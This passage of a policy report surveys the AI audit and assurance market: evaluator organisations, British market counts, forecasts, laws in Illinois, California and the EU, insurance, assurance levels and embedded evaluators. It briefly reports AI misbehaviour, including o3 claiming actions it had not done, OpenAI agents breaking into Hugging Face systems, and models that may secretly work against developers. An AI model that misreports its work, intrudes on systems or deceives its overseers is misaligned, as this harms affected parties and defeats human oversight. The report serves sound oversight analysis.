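Some of those customers could be companies whose models Apollo evaluates. This conflict of interest is wider than when a company simply pays for its own audit, because a harsh report could lose Apollo a software sale as well as the next evaluation. Merrill's electrical laboratory tried to avoid a similar conflict by barring its staff from consulting on products that failed. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first.

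Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, builds software that helps people read the enormous records AI agents produce. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo use it. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it often claimed to have done things it had not done.

Governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access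 after 17 days.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that issued electrical safety rules in 1914 under an earlier name. The centre opened as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025.

| Specialist body | Started | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Advai | 2020 | customers |
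| Apollo Research | May 2023 | grants, and investors since 2026 |
| METR | 2023 | donations |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | government |
| Transluce | October 2024 | mostly donations |

Advai was founded before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The frontier evaluators were founded after the release, though METR's staff had already been doing similar work at another non-profit.

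### Counting the British market

Britain seems to have measured its AI assurance industry more carefully than any other country. The consultancy Frontier Economics, commissioned by DSIT, estimated that firms supplying AI assurance employed 12,572 people in 2024 and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms.

| Kind of supplier | Firms |
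|---|---|
| Specialised in AI assurance | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Companies that check the AI they use in-house | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

Diversified firms, which sell AI assurance alongside other services, make up more than a third of the firms counted but provide very few of the jobs. Specialised firms and AI developers employ 96 percent of the workforce, so the other 215 firms share about 500 jobs, an average of two or three each.

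Excluding AI developers makes a much bigger difference. Without them, the British industry would be worth about £0.4 billion and employ about 5,000 people. The specialised firms produced £0.36 billion of the value added. If they produced as much per worker as the industry as a whole, they had about 4,500 of the jobs, and the developers had about 7,600. A developer that sells testing tools does useful work but is not an independent check on its own models. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did not trust assurance from a profit-seeking developer alone.

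The count also leaves out non-profits, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services, so it would exclude METR even if METR were British.

An earlier government study found 17 specialised firms in 2023. Some of the rise to 84 must be real growth, but the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and researchers looking specifically for assurance firms will probably find more of them.

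Frontier Economics forecast that value added would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Its report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, assumes growth at about the rate of the previous five years, which works out at roughly 18 percent a year for 11 years. Few industries grow that fast for so long, though this one is starting from an unusually small base.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the government's forecast to £18.8 billion by 2035, on the condition that barriers to AI adoption come down. That would need growth of about 30 percent a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a similar sum but date it to 2030. The higher forecast starts from the same 2024 figures, which the industry association techUK was still quoting in September 2026, and does not rest on a new count of firms.

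Frontier Economics thinks the market is smaller than it should be, for four reasons. Buyers cannot easily judge what they are buying, the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Some of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the check, just as safe wiring in one house protects the neighbours. Nobody knows how AI or its rules will develop. Firms that would gain from common standards have trouble agreeing on them. The gap between what suppliers earned and what buyers might have spent was between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a wide range that mainly reflects how little is known about demand.

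DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders. Almost all had heard of risk assessments, but only 35 percent had heard of red teaming. Most buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputations.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Commercial forecasters mostly count software sales. Gartner (2026) predicted in August that the world would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. Its figures for 2026, in millions of dollars, are:

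| Segment | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 |
| AI usage control | 433 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 |
| AI gateways | 251 |
| Other | 1,368 |

Nearly half of the total is in the "other" row, which the announcement does not break down. The governance row also conflicts with Gartner's February forecast of $492 million in AI governance spending in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. Gartner may have defined the category more narrowly in August, or expected less spending, but neither announcement explains the change.

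Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software at $15.8 billion in 2030, about 15 times Gartner's forecast. At 30 percent annual growth, that implies about $3.3 billion in 2024, already several times Gartner's figure for 2026. The forecasts therefore seem to differ mainly because the firms count different products as governance software, not because they expect different growth rates.

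Analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, give the highest estimate: they expect a global AI assurance market of $276 billion by 2030. Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* uses their work to argue for British government support. Their estimate covers firms working on the safety, security and reliability of AI products, which could include much of ordinary software testing. To reach $276 billion, AI assurance would have to grow within four years to more than the size of today's whole information security industry.

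The British count cannot be compared directly with Gartner's either, because DSIT's figure includes consultants and developers' staff, while Gartner's is mainly for software and platforms. DSIT's £1.01 billion for Britain was worth about $1.3 billion in 2024, and Gartner's growth rates imply that the whole world spent about $1.5 billion on securing AI in 2025, yet Britain does not have most of the world's AI assurance. Adding the two figures would count some firms twice and still miss the non-profits.

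The most useful figure for independent checking in Britain is £0.4 billion. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the world. All the figures for 2027 and later are forecasts by firms that sell research to companies in the market they are forecasting.

### How many people check the frontier developers?

METR discloses the most. The New York Times profile put its staff at 30 in April 2026. METR's website now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff, so it probably employs 35 to 40 people. *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page on the charity-data site Impala, reports an annual operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, before some of that hiring.

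METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding program linked to TED. METR received about $17 million and RAND about $21 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written summary of METR's announcement. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than the one its co-founder Beth Barnes described in an online post, which allowed some gifts from staff. One of METR's donors is the UK AI Security Institute, which also evaluates AI systems.

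Transluce has 20 employees, according to its page on the jobs site Built In. It aimed to raise $11 million in a year, though its actual income may have been lower, and earned about 20 percent of its funding from paid work.

Apollo Research's size is harder to estimate because Apollo did not say how much its investors put in. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant to Apollo of about $2.2 million. Apollo used six evaluators over four months for a pilot with OpenAI that it described in November 2026.

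If Apollo employs as many people as METR, the three groups have at most about 100 staff. Together they probably spend between $20 million and $40 million a year, though this is a guess based on one reported budget and one fundraising target. Even $40 million is about a seventh of Gartner's lower forecast for governance platforms.

Other organisations examine frontier models too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR. Accenture employs hundreds of thousands of people, but few of them can be evaluating AI models. The government institutes add more staff and money. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million, several times what the three private groups spend in a year.

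Some related non-profits have more money than the evaluators. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly three times METR's reported yearly budget. Epoch AI measures what models can do but does not audit the companies that build them. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Charitable money is therefore available for AI safety, but auditing is only one of its uses.

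A lack of money still limits evaluators' hiring, because they compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limited its recruiting because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay.

### What the British roadmap found missing

The September 2025 roadmap covers independent suppliers, which are only a small part of the British market. Buyers cannot tell how good these suppliers are, so Akerlof's problem arises twice. A company that buys assurance because its customers cannot judge its AI may be unable to judge the assurance either. DSIT had already cited a World Privacy Forum study in which about 38 percent of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, technical standards were still developing, and none of the existing AI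 assurance certificates had UKAS accreditation.

Suppliers also struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, ethics and technical standards, all of which an AI auditor may need to know. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that firms train auditors themselves because practical courses are scarce and expensive.

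Assessors also struggle to get the information they need. Companies may withhold it to protect trade secrets, or because they do not realise how risky their systems are. There is no agreement on what an assessor needs to see, so companies also worry that sharing too much will weaken their security. Developers already have access to their own models, which helps explain why they are the largest group of suppliers of AI assurance.

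The roadmap's last concern is that testing methods will fall behind AI. Assurance firms have little reason to pay for research when they cannot inspect the newest systems, and Britain had few places where they could work on new methods with AI developers.

The government's main remedy is a consortium to turn AI assurance into a profession. Chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, it started work on 9 June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need. A certification scheme for professionals would come later, probably starting with auditors.

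The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, now leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. An £11 million innovation fund for the whole country was about to take applications in September 2026. The fund equals about 1 percent of DSIT's figure for the industry's yearly value added. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

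These measures all help suppliers, but none provides them with customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute should help define the government's requirements for buying assurance for uses such as critical infrastructure, and that UKAS should certify the firms that qualify. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit, which is now security research.

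## Who or what makes AI companies pay for outside checks?

As of December 2026, very little makes AI companies pay for outside checks. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published one. Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the European Union has postponed its main assessment deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, most of the pressure comes from customers, insurers and the companies' own promises.

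| Source of demand | Who needs a check | Starts | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring rule | employers that use automated hiring tools | July 2023 | up to $1,500 per violation |
| Illinois Act | developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | January 2028 | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | some biometric systems, then some products that contain AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
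| California and Virginia laws of 2026 | nobody | no date | none |
| White House accord | the six companies that signed | September 2026 | none in the accord |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | suppliers whose customers ask for it | October 2026 | lost sales |
| AI insurance | companies that want cover | already on sale | no cover, or a higher price |

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Cooley's guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), neither state requires an independent audit, so Illinois is the first to require one.

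The Act applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must be audited. Perhaps ten companies meet both tests. The Act also covers a narrow set of risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk under the Act as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act therefore doesn't cover harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time.

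From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces such risks. On the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire an auditor. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the auditor's job, but legislators amended and passed this version on the way to the final law, so some details may differ. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents, though the company may require auditors to read these on its premises and take no copies.

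The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In the engrossed version, their copy is also redacted. The first public reports will therefore probably appear well into 2028.

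A company that skips the audit, hides an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is negligible. The fines alone would not persuade a company determined not to comply, but a frontier developer also has customers, investors and regulators elsewhere who would notice an open refusal.

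The Act could still bring the auditors substantial income. If ten companies each paid $2 million a year, an invented figure, the audits would bring in $20 million, which is probably at least half the combined annual spending of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

The law might not survive until 2028 in its present form. Illinois passed it even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the engrossed version, if Washington introduced audit and incident-reporting rules at least as strict, a developer could comply with Illinois law by following those instead.

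### California and Virginia regulate auditors without creating customers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits of the largest models from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 9 September 2026 he signed two milder laws.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation". Applicants will have to show technical expertise, describe their methods and manage conflicts of interest. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example for misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, included a new state commission to write standards for assessing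 AI, but the final law does not.

Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

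The law does offer one weak incentive. If an AI system injures somebody who then sues, the developer can point out that an auditor examined the system against a standard identified under the law. That evidence is relevant, but it does not decide the case. An early version of the bill would have given developers with an approved certificate a formal defence against some claims. This would have been a much stronger reason to buy a certificate, but also riskier for victims, because a lenient certifier could have weakened their cases.

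The companion law, AB 1405, regulates who may sell audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must avoid financial and employment ties that would compromise their judgement, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because their own board already supervises them.

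A register of auditors could raise demand indirectly by helping buyers tell good auditors from bad ones. Akerlof suggested licensing as a remedy for the same problem in "The Market for Lemons". But California's register doesn't have to open until a year after Illinois's first compulsory audits can begin. California's criteria for a good auditor are due on the same day that those audits can begin. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for the safety of frontier models.

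Virginia has only asked for a study of independent AI verifiers. The governor approved the bill, HB 797, on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). In its *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asked a legislative commission to examine whether a system for independent verifiers would be feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission recommended such a system, it also had to consider licensing the verifiers. Its report was due on 1 November. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, says it expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

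### Europe's deadlines moved

The EU's AI Act was due to apply its rules for most "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

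- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The first group therefore has 16 more months. These dates have a limited effect on outside checking, because most stand-alone systems will never need an outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can do its own assessment, keep the required documents and declare that the software complies. The main exception is biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the maker needs an assessment by an outside body approved by a member state unless it has fully followed official European standards. For AI inside products, existing product law determines whether an outside check is needed, and it already requires one for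 many medical devices.

The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other stand-alone systems. The text in force before the July amendment, which SpringLex reproduces, requires the Commission to consider whether enough approved bodies would be available, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason not to extend outside assessment.

Frontier developers come under a different part of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for serious risks. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also calls for qualified outside evaluators unless the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signing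 is voluntary, but fines for breaking the underlying rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for a company of Google's size would be far more than Illinois can impose.

Other governments have gone further for some uses. Cooley reports that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms pay for independent audits, though that law is about online content.

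### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that a company training or deploying frontier models should set up. Engineers run controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then checks them too. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

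Large companies manage financial risk in much the same way. The board committee is useful because an outside auditor who reports only to the managers responsible for a fault has little influence if they ignore it.

The accord leaves a lot open. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, so it has little room to define who counts as independent, how often the outsider should come or what the outsider may see. Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish the results. The accord's wording also accepts either an "auditor or evaluator", though the two do different jobs. An evaluator might spend two weeks testing whether one model can help someone build a weapon, while an auditor might spend months checking whether the company follows its own rules.

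The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that laws might eventually follow. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that publicly promised audits and then did not commission them. It has taken similar action over broken privacy promises.

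Earlier voluntary promises suggest what to expect. In 2023 the White House obtained commitments from leading AI companies, including one to test models with outside help before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. Companies may do more than they disclose, so the scores probably understate their efforts, but outsiders cannot rely on undisclosed work.

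### Customers and insurers

Most companies that buy AI assurance today do so because someone they do business with expects it. The most common example is the SOC 2 report, which accountants issue. It can show that a supplier limits which staff can open customer files, but it was not designed to show whether an outsider could trick the supplier's AI agent into handing over those files.

The AIUC-1 standard is meant to fill that gap. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to insure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standard covers risks such as leaks of private data, false answers, harmful output and attacks on the agent. A certificate lasts a year, but the agent must pass new technical tests at least every three months to keep it. This addresses a weakness of the yearly card-security assessments,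 which could miss changes between visits.

In October 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and AIUC announced an offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the partners' claim that it is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The claim is promotional, and no evidence yet shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. The partnership matters more for how it could spread certification, because accounting firms already visit thousands of software suppliers every year to examine their controls and can now offer an AI certificate on the same visit.

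No law requires the certificate, so companies will need it only if enough buyers insist on it. A small supplier that loses a bank's business for lack of a certificate will see it as compulsory. A frontier developer is in a stronger position because customers who want the most capable models have few alternatives.

Insurers are adding pressure by withdrawing cover. Ordinary business policies usually did not mention AI, which left insurers exposed to losses they had never charged for. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some other policies that applies to almost any use of AI. If a shop's chatbot libels a customer and the shop's policy has such an exclusion, the shop would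 have to pay any damages itself.

The gap creates a market for separate AI policies. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers as well as businesses, has sold cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that began by testing AI systems, launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such insurers have a reason to test a system before they cover it, as the fire insurers once inspected wiring. AIUC, unusually, both writes the standard and arranges the insurance. This could discourage it from setting a lax standard, which would lead to claims, provided that AIUC bears a good part of the losses itself rather than passing them all to other insurers.

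Insurance reaches the frontier developers less easily. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe in Illinois. No insurer can sensibly price an event that has never happened and might bankrupt everyone who covered it. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, similarly predicts that insurance will deal mainly with legal liability. Insurers also need good assurance before they can price AI risks, so for now they cannot create it.

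### The Hugging Face intrusion came after the bills

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The intrusion became the standard example in arguments for outside checks. Judging by the dates, though, the 2026 laws were not another case of regulation following a disaster.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Virginia's governor approves the study of verifiers |
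| 29 May | Illinois's audit bill is in its final form |
| 6 July | Illinois's governor signs it |
| 6 August | Meta has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting AI security incidents |
| 3 September | The New York Times covers the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 9 September | California's governor signs both auditor laws |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

The May date comes from LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which tracks the Illinois bill. The newspaper's report is the one the Transparency Coalition links to, and the intrusion happened earlier. The Coalition, which took part in the debates over these laws, writes that state lawmakers were already laying the foundation before the intrusion. California's SB 813 dates from early 2025, and its idea of compulsory audits is older.

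The content of the Illinois law also suggests that it was not a response to the intrusion. The engrossed version requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. An intrusion that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would seem to count only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A law drafted in response to the intrusion would probably have included unauthorised access to another company's systems.

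The incidents had a clearer effect on the accord, which tells companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. So public alarm produced a voluntary promise within weeks, but not a mandate in California, where the governor signed a law without one six days after the New York Times report. Reformers already had a bill ready, as they did before the elixir deaths of 1937, but the AI incidents had not killed anyone.

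### Is demand too low?

The Partnership on AI's report concludes that demand for independent assurance "does not reflect its value". It finds that demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, and all three are still weak. Assessors also struggle to get access to systems and documents, which lowers the quality of their work and gives buyers less reason to pay for it. The report recommends raising awareness of AI risks and improving assessors' quality, and suggests that governments may have to require access directly.

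The Partnership on AI's conclusion that companies buy too little assurance fits Frontier Economics' view that the British market is smaller than it should be. Both conclusions depend on knowing what assurance is worth, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. The Partnership on AI exists to promote responsible AI practices, so it was unlikely to conclude that companies are buying enough.

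A sceptical buyer could argue that demand for outside checks is low, and should be, because companies learn too little from them to justify paying much. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, favours independent assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) concedes that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that experts agree little about the main risks or how they might arise.

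That answer is persuasive for a company whose AI can harm only the company and its customers. It is much less persuasive for frontier models, because if one helps somebody attack a power grid, most of the victims will be bystanders. The case for compulsory audits therefore depends more on who might be hurt than on how many companies currently buy outside checks.

### Do mandates produce only paper?

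New York City offers the best evidence for the objection that companies will satisfy an audit mandate with paperwork alone. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool that plays a large part in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

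In the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 200 of 400 men (50 percent) and 120 of 300 women (40 percent), the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.4 would meet the audit rule by publishing the number, although the employer could still be breaking discrimination law.

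Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool matters enough to a hiring decision for the law to apply, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means that the employer broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover its tool.

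Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

New York employers had good reason not to publish their ratios. A poor ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case worth millions, while the fine for a first violation was at most $500. The problem was therefore less that employers complied only on paper than that they did not comply at all.

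The Illinois Act avoids several of these mistakes. It covers only a few well-known companies, so a missing report would be obvious. Both tests for inclusion are numerical, so a developer cannot easily decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The maximum penalty is 2,000 times New York's for a first violation. The Act also protects employees who report violations, which gives the attorney general a source of information besides the auditor.

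Paper compliance is a greater danger in the framework itself. Each developer writes its own and can be fined for breaking it, so its lawyers have a reason to remove any promise specific enough to break. "We will test for biological risks with appropriate experts" is easier to honour than "we will not release a model that scores above 50 percent on this test". An auditor could truthfully report that a company that made the first promise had substantially complied. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators by exposing the gap between a company's policies and its practice, and a vague policy leaves less of a gap.

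American drug law shows that legally required checks can improve after a poor start. The first efficacy trials that companies submitted after 1962 were often flawed, but FDA officials could keep a drug off the market until the evidence improved. Illinois officials will receive AI companies' audit reports, and from 2029 they must publish a yearly review, in which they can recommend changes to the law. But they cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even if its audit report is bad.

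## How much can AI auditors verify today?

Outside auditors can measure much of what an AI model can do, and with enough access they can check whether a company did the safety work it describes. They cannot yet show that a model will behave safely in use. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage, which becomes a weaker reason as models improve.

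### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, so customers learn little from hearing only that a company passed. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Whether one system seems to have the properties claimed, if that information is honest | Peak of current practice |
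| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and takes less on trust | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Checks most claims directly, across systems and procedures | Whether the claims hold, including errors that are hard to find | Not feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes almost nothing for granted | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not feasible |

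Suppose a company says its model refuses to help make weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor might spend two weeks testing a copy the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff, read records of past failures and check whether managers followed their own rules for releasing models. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the tested copy matched the model in use, that the records were complete, and that the company was not running an unfiltered version somewhere else.

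Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments used only public information and public products. Developers who shared more did so under private contracts, and could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor published. METR (2026) described a typical check of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

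Auditors cannot yet achieve AAL-3 or AAL-4, partly because they would need to check information that companies consider too sensitive to hand over. An AI system could analyse the confidential data and give the auditor only the result, but researchers still have to make such tools trustworthy. There are also too few qualified auditors. The best-known groups have at most about 100 staff in total.

### Evaluators inside the companies

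Testing a finished model just before its release comes too late to catch some dangers, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

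Two companies began such arrangements in autumn 2026.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Employees' statements need confirmation |
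| Transluce, six weeks from early December | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the widest access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

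On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic by giving outsiders employee-level access. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise, but points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible evaluators. Goodfire's work, unlike the other evaluators', mostly helps OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to a contractor's.

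Under the conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors should see findings that the public cannot.

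Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask evaluators to delay publication and may remove confidential evidence, but it has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

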